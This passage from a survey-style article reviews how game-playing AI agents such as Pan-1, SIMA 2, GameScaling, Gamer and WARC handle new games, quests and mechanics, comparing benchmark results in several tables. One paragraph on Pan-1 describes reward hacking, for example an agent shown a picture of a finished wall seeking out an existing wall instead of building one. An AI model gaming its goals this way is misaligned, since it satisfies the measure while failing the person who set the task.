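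This division also helps locate failures. STEVE-1's sensitivity to wording suggests that it translates text into goals unreliably. But better language understanding would not have helped it build a tower directly, because Lifshitz and colleagues gave it that goal as a video.

Pantograph's *A General Goal-Conditioned Minecraft Model* (2026) describes Pan-1, a model with 4 billion parameters that receives a picture of the desired result. Alex, one of the company's founders, said in an online discussion that it had learned from about 500,000 hours of Minecraft video. Like Video PreTraining, Pan-1 learns from videos that do not record the player's key presses, but it does not start by inferring them.

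Instead, Pan-1 learns a value function, which estimates how likely the player is to reach a given picture from the current one. As in STEVE-1, later frames of the same video serve as goals. The estimate can be used to judge each step of a long task. If the goal is a complete wall and the estimate rises from 0.3 to 0.5 when the player places a stone in a gap, that was probably a good step. A smaller set of recordings with key presses then teaches the model which actions produce such changes.

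Pantograph gave Pan-1 goals it had not specifically trained on, such as extending a cobblestone wall, getting out of the snow, and harvesting and replanting crops. This is broader generalization than learning a fixed list of commands, though all the goals belong to one familiar game. Alex contrasted Pan-1 with Dreamer, which needs a hand-written reward for each task. Alex also said Pan-1 was much less consistent than ordinary scripted game characters but could do a wider range of things.

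Pantograph also discusses reward hacking, or scoring well without doing what the person wanted. Goals given as pictures make this possible. An agent shown a picture of a finished wall could look for a similar wall elsewhere instead of building one. A picture also contains details the person may not care about, such as the time of day, and it cannot easily express "don't" or "before nightfall". Pan-1 does not accept instructions in words, so unknown words are not a problem for it, but Pantograph plans to add language to larger models.

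### Understanding a request and being able to do it

There is a strong case for relying on a pretrained language model to understand instructions. *SIMA 2* describes its predecessor as often brittle when given new instructions, and explains how researchers moved from pretrained word representations to sentence representations and then to whole pretrained models. With each step, agents got more of their knowledge of language from pretraining and needed less of it from their action data. SIMA 2 needed such knowledge to find the house "colored like a ripe tomato".

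But Gemini Pro, with at least as much knowledge of language, completed few of the SIMA 2 team's tasks without game training. JARVIS-VLA first trains a vision-language model on Minecraft knowledge and on recognizing and locating things in the game's images, then teaches it to act from recordings. Wizwand's *Mine Blocks on MCU*, a collection of published results, lists an average success rate of 88% for JARVIS-VLA at mining logs, dirt and stone. A version of the same base model that learned by imitation alone reached 73%, and STEVE-1 reached 36%. Instructions like "Mine dirt" are easy to understand, so the gain over imitation alone probably came from recognizing and locating blocks better, not from understanding more requests.

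Other agents built on vision-language models still fail most Minecraft tasks. *3A-VLA* (2026) reports success rates of 33.5% for exploring and handling objects, 34.8% for menus and 35.4% for combat. It improved on the earlier agent OpenHA by helping the model pick out what matters for its next action. The gains were largest in combat, where the picture changes quickly.

*Minecraft Agent*, an experiment by an individual developer, EmberJin, separates language from skill more directly. EmberJin trained Qwen3.5-9B on more than 200,000 recordings of people playing, then tested it on 202 simple mining and combat tasks. The trained model succeeded in between 15% and 16% of attempts with three recent images in its context, and in 24.9% with 29 images. The instructions were the same, so the improvement came from seeing more of what had just happened.

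Researchers can make this distinction by scoring an agent's choice of target separately from its success. *RoboFollow* (2026) does this for robots and finds that small changes to the wording or scene sharply reduce performance. In Fang and colleagues' new tasks, π0.5 touched the right object in 30.8% of attempts but finished the task in only 13.2%, so it failed more than half the time even when it touched the right object.

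## How agents fail in new games

An agent that follows instructions well can still fail in an unfamiliar game. The keys may do different things, objects may be hard to recognize, and touching a glowing tile may open a door or end the game. If all of these change at once and the agent fails, its score doesn't show which change caused the failure. The most useful studies therefore change one thing at a time, in either the training or the test.

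### More hours or more worlds

Game2Player's results don't show whether the agent improved because its examples came from more games or because it had more examples. Luo and colleagues describe a study that separates these two explanations, in which Kuan Zhang and colleagues continued training pretrained models on gameplay. They varied the amount of play, the variety of worlds and the size of the model across 120 configurations. According to TechNode's *MiHoYo team open-sources GameScaling models that control games* (2026), the team released eight of the models, which are named GameScaling, have 800 million to 27 billion parameters and are all built on Qwen3.5.

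More play improved the models' results in the games they had trained on. Training in more varied worlds improved their results in related worlds, but helped little in very different ones.

Training also went through two phases. In the first, a model learns the interface, and its play improves in many worlds at once. For example, learning that walking means holding a key down helps as much on a spaceship as in a forest. In the second, it learns facts about the particular worlds in its data, such as which rocks contain iron, and its play improves only in those worlds and similar ones. An agent's scores in its training games can therefore keep rising long after it has stopped improving in very different games.

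Jiang and colleagues also found that the better kind of demonstration depended on the benchmark. On PlayerBench, whose games come from the same collection as Game2Player's training games, 190,000 examples from vision-language models raised a 4-billion-parameter model's progress from 12.7% to 25.1%. Seven times as many examples from programs raised it only to 17.3%. On GameWorld, which another team built, models trained only on the programs' examples did best. Jiang and colleagues think this is because the programs' precisely timed key presses carry over to games outside the collection.

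Training an agent for many hours in one game does not seem to make it good at others, even when that game is as varied as Minecraft. Kaneko (2026), in *なんでもやれる『マインクラフト』を1600時間分学んだAIは、「別のゲームも上手くなるのか」研究。上手くならない*, reports that an AI trained on 1,600 hours of Minecraft did not get better at other games. Liu and colleagues saw the same with a version of Script2Play trained only on Minecraft, which succeeded in 45.9% of Minecraft tasks but averaged 0.028 out of 1 on the five OmniGameArena games. The full Script2Play, which also trained on generated Roblox games, averaged 0.640, though it started from a newer base model.

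GameScaling's 9-billion-parameter model averaged 0.361 on the same five games, but its scores varied widely. It scored 0.780 in the combat game Monster Shoot and 0.080 in Last Stand, a dodging game in which random key presses score 0.088. The 800-million-parameter version scored 0.316 in Monster Shoot and 0.102 in Last Stand. The larger model was no better at dodging. It was probably better at shooting, although the margins of error are wide with only five attempts per game.

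The comparison also includes NitroGen, whose own team did not publish a zero-shot result for a held-out game. It averaged 0.064, close to random play on the three games for which Liu and colleagues report a random score. The test is harsh for NitroGen because it cannot receive the written instructions that come with the games.

### A new quest in a familiar game

Gamer, an agent that builds on the GameScaling study, did much better on a narrower kind of novelty. Luo and colleagues describe three stages of training, which all use the same keyboard and mouse controls.

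1. **Continued pretraining.** The model learned from about 2,400 hours of play, taken from public collections and from Honkai: Star Rail.
2. **Instruction tuning.** It then trained on about 1,000 hours of annotated play in Honkai: Star Rail.
3. **Reinforcement learning.** Finally, it played online and earned rewards that the game itself could verify.

The team held out two side quests and measured how often the agent achieved their milestones. Its success rates on the two quests were 34.4% and 47.9% after the first stage, and 80.0% and 83.6% after the third. These figures don't separate the effect of the instructions from that of the rewards. A quest can have several milestones, so the agent may finish the whole quest less often than it achieves each milestone.

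The quests were new to Gamer, but it had already learned the menus, the controls and the way Honkai: Star Rail marks objectives. The first Lumine agent faced a harder test because it played the game's opening chapter without having trained on the game.

Improvement of this kind can spread easily within a game. In the puzzle games of *Witness* (2026), reinforcement learning on one fixed set of levels also improved play on unseen layouts with the same rules. The Procgen agents, which started from random weights, had needed as many as 10,000 levels. The *Witness* team concluded that it could vary the rules instead of the levels.

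### Failing because the game does not wait

Gamer also compared its model with GPT-5.6 Sol on four public game benchmarks, first with the games paused during each decision, then without pauses. The Gamer model in this test had 8 billion parameters and had completed only the first stage of training.

| Model | Average score, paused | Average score, running |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 52.1 | 17.6 |
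| Gamer after pretraining | 33.9 | 29.5 |

GPT-5.6 Sol led Gamer by 18 points when the games paused while the agent chose its next action, but trailed by 12 when they kept running. It evidently worked out what to do better than Gamer did, but too slowly to keep up with a running game.

A newer model had the same problem in Grand Theft Auto V. Lu and colleagues divided ten of the game's missions into 47 parts and gave GPT-6.2 Sol direct control of the gamepad. It succeeded in 74.47% of the parts with the game paused and 36.17% without pauses. ZETA's controller, which had been trained on the game, succeeded in 66.0% without pauses.

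How much an agent's success rate falls when games aren't paused also depends on the software around the model. When Zhao and colleagues stopped pausing the GameWorld games, Claude Opus 5.5's success rate fell from 67.1% to 41.2% with the VISTA harness, but only from 72.4% to 67.6% with AutoPILOT, which lets the model write programs that play for it. Pausing the game makes a test less representative of real play, but it makes it easier to tell whether the agent knows what to do.

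### Timing and steering in unfamiliar browser games

In *Conflict-Aware Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation*, Yi, Yang and colleagues (2026) used paused browser games to study how skills from a few games combine in a new one. They trained one copy of a 4-billion-parameter model on two timing games, Boxel Rebound and Stack, then tested it in GeoDash, where the player jumps over spikes. They trained a second copy on three steering games, Breakout, NS-Shaft and Cubefield, then tested it in Doodle Jump, where a character bounces upward from platform to platform.

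In each training game, a program that could read the game's internal data taught the model. The model first learned from the programs' demonstrations. It then played by itself while the programs corrected it, much as in APPRENTICE.

Even choosing between two known actions can go wrong in a new game. The model writes each action as a command made up of tokens, and the probability of a command is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so long commands tend to lose. Suppose "wait" is one token with a probability of 0.3, while "move left" is three tokens with a probability of 0.6 each. The longer command has a total probability of 0.6³ = 0.22, so the model waits. Yi and colleagues therefore averaged over the L tokens y₁, …, y_L of each command a:

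s(a) = (1/L) Σ log p(yᵢ | screen, instructions, earlier tokens)

"Move left" now scores log 0.6 = −0.51, higher than "wait" at log 0.3 = −1.20. In GeoDash, this change raised successes from 0 to 11 in 30 attempts, but in Doodle Jump it lowered them from 5 to 2.

A harder problem is that the games teach conflicting habits. In NS-Shaft, the player steers towards objects to land on them, while in Cubefield the player steers away to avoid a crash. The team couldn't ask which habit suits Doodle Jump without using Doodle Jump data. Instead, it trained a specialist on each game and measured how well that specialist predicted the right actions across all the training games. If C is a specialist's average error, its teacher's corrections receive the weight

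γ = M × [0.9 × eᶻ / Σeᶻ + 0.1/M]

z = (mean of C − C) / (spread of C)

where M is the number of training games and the sum covers all of them. NS-Shaft received a weight of 2.00, Breakout 0.74 and Cubefield 0.26. With only two games, z is always 1 for the better specialist and −1 for the other, so the weights are always 1.69 and 0.31, however small the difference between them. In the timing experiment, the method therefore decided only which game should count for more.

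The weights made a large difference to the first task in each new game.

| Model | GeoDash, successes in 30 | Doodle Jump, successes in 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 | 3 |
| Best specialist trained on one game | 14 | 6 |
| All teachers weighted equally | 7 | 8 |
| Teachers weighted by the formula | 26 | 24 |
| Best rival method | 19 | 12 |

In the timing experiment, the best specialist had trained on Boxel Rebound, and it did better alone than the specialists did when weighted equally. Training on the wrong game can be worse than no training. A specialist trained only on Stack, where the player lines up blocks, never succeeded in GeoDash and crashed about 3,000 times.

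On the second task in each new game, every method scored 0 out of 30 because the target was too far away to reach in time. Each attempt ends after 100 steps, and the agent needs about 75 to 80 to reach the first target. The second target is twice as far in GeoDash and two and a half times as far in Doodle Jump. The distance covered is therefore better evidence of whether the skills transferred than the scores are. In Doodle Jump, the trained model got 39.4% of the way and the best rival 24.3%. In GeoDash, the trained model got 58.0% of the way, slightly less than the best rival's 59.6%.

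Success counts on the first task can also be misleading. In GeoDash, the untrained model got 92.0% of the way to the target on average and the trained model got 95.5%, but this small improvement in control raised the number of successes from 0 to 26. A policy that jumped at a fixed rhythm without using the screen succeeded 16 times. The trained model did rely on the screen. When Yi and colleagues froze the picture at the first frame, its successes fell from 26 to 1 in GeoDash and from 24 to 0 in Doodle Jump.

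Other tests in new games may have the same weakness. Zhao and colleagues found that random actions, or no actions at all, could complete 34 of GameWorld's 170 tasks within a minute.

### Which games are similar enough?

Yi and colleagues measured progress in four more unseen games. They estimated each game's distance from the training games by averaging the difference in controls and the difference in how the game responds.

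| New game | Skill from training | Distance | Gain in progress (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core Ball | Timing | 0.466 | 19.8 |
| GeoDash | Timing | 0.502 | 7.7 |
| Chrome Dino | Timing | 0.596 | 3.9 |
| Doodle Jump | Steering | 0.232 | 25.4 |
| Edge Surf | Steering | 0.336 | 46.9 |
| Pac-Man | Steering | 0.339 | 12.7 |

The gain tends to shrink as games get more distant from the training games. But Edge Surf and Pac-Man are almost equally distant, and the gain was nearly four times as large in Edge Surf as in Pac-Man. Edge Surf involves steering around obstacles, which the model had practised. A single measure of distance evidently doesn't capture everything that makes two games similar for a player.

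Transfer can also work in only one direction, which a single distance between two games cannot show. In *Investigating Knowledge Transfer Across Interactive Dialogue Games*, Momentè, Shopnil and colleagues (2026) trained a language model separately on 15 roles from nine text games and tested each version on the other roles. In several pairs, training on one game improved results on the other, but training on the other made results on the first worse. Sometimes training on a different game worked better than training on the tested game itself. In Codenames, one player gives clues that should lead a partner to certain words. A model trained in that role scored 0.27 in it, while one trained to pick out a grid of symbols from its description scored 0.44. How similarly two games changed the model's weights hardly predicted whether they would help each other. Text games involve no timing or mouse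 control, so the pattern may differ in video games, but these results are a reason not to judge similarity by appearance.

### Learning from the new game

People also play a new game poorly at first. The human beginners in SIMA 2's tests were no longer beginners after two or three tasks, which suggests that how fast an agent learns may be a better test than how well it plays at first.

Luo and colleagues describe REGENT, an agent that adapts to a new game without changing its weights. During play, it searches demonstrations of the game for moments that resemble the current one and retrieves them along with the actions the demonstrator took. A pretrained policy uses these examples to choose the next action.

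Someone still has to provide the demonstrations, and the agent has to know the format of the game's observations and actions in advance. Luo and colleagues also point out that moments that look alike may require different actions. For example, a player at a locked door should open it if they have the key and look elsewhere if they don't.

Another system, Twin, works out the rules for itself. It writes a program that imitates the game, checks the program against what has happened so far, and uses it to plan. An action that earns no points can still be worthwhile if it reveals a rule, such as what happens when two objects collide.

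In *How Many Exposures Does a World Model Need?*, Onoda, Kawano and colleagues (2026) measured how much experience it takes to learn such rules. They used 20 games from ARC-AGI-3, each displayed on a 64×64 grid of colored cells. They used the games' code to identify 69 recurring mechanics, such as a tile that rotates any object placed on it, and counted each occurrence of a mechanic as one exposure.

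Most of the screen stays the same from one step to the next, so a model that merely copies the last frame gets 98.8% of the cells right. Onoda and colleagues therefore scored only the cells that a mechanic changed:

accuracy = changed cells predicted correctly / all changed cells

A model counts as having learned a mechanic once its average accuracy over all exposures so far reaches 70% and stays at or above that level. If it scores 0%, 50%, 100%, 100% and 100% on its first five exposures, the average reaches 70% at the fifth.

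WARC, a world model with 35 million parameters, was trained on recordings of people playing other ARC-AGI-3 games. In a new game, it predicts the next frame, compares the prediction with the real one and adjusts its weights 20 times before the next step. It learned half the mechanics within 36 exposures and 62% within 100, more than twice the share of any other method tested. With its weights fixed, WARC learned few of the mechanics. DreamerV3's world model also updated its weights after every step but still did poorly, so updating alone was not enough.

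In another experiment, training on more games improved WARC's predictions in a new game only after it had also learned from that game. The extra games had prepared the model to learn, but a zero-shot test would not have shown this benefit. This result comes from only one training run and five held-out games.

Predicting a game is easier than playing it. In the main test, WARC learned from recordings in which people chose every action, so it did not have to decide what to try. To test it in play, the team combined WARC with a fixed method of exploring, and this tripled the method's score for efficient play. Most of the gain came from learning during the test. Learning the rules of a 3D game from its images could take far more experience, because the games in these tests are turn-based, show almost everything on the screen and respond the same way every time.

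### What each system had to cope with

Because of these differences, saying that an agent "worked in an unseen game" can describe a small achievement or a large one. The table lists the tests roughly from most to least familiar.

| System | What the test held out | Most similar training experience | Adaptation to the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamer | Instruction: two side quests | The same game | None |
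| XLand agent | Map and goals | Same objects, physics and controls | None in the main test |
| AdA | Map and hidden rules | Same physics and controls | Repeated trials, fixed weights |
| Lumine 2, expansion | Map and story | The main game | None |
| Lumine | Two games | A game of the same genre, in one case from the same developer | None |
| Lumine 2, unseen titles | 14 games | 134 games, some of them close relatives | None, but a prompt for each game |
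| SIMA | Each world in turn | Other 3D worlds with similar controls | None |
| SIMA 2 | ASKA and Minecraft | Another survival game, plus text and images about Minecraft | None in the main test |
| Multi-Game Decision Transformer | Five Atari games | 41 other Atari games | Fine-tuning on 1% of the recordings |
| Gato | One Atari game | Other Atari games | Fine-tuning on demonstrations |
| NitroGen | One game at a time | More than 1,000 other games | Fine-tuning on 30 to 240 hours of video |
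| Yi and colleagues' model | GeoDash or Doodle Jump | Two or three games that use the same skill | None |
| Game-TARS | Four browser games and ViZDoom | Hundreds of games, including other shooters | None, but written rules for the browser games |
| Game2Player | PlayerBench and GameWorld | 518 other web games | None |
| Script2Play | Five Unreal Engine games and ViZDoom | Generated games built around similar skills | None |
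| REGENT | Whole games | Other games | Retrieved demonstrations, fixed weights |
| WARC | ARC-AGI-3 games | Other ARC-AGI-3 games | New weights after every step |
| General-purpose model with VISTA | ARC-AGI-3 games | No game-specific training | Memory of the session, fixed weights |
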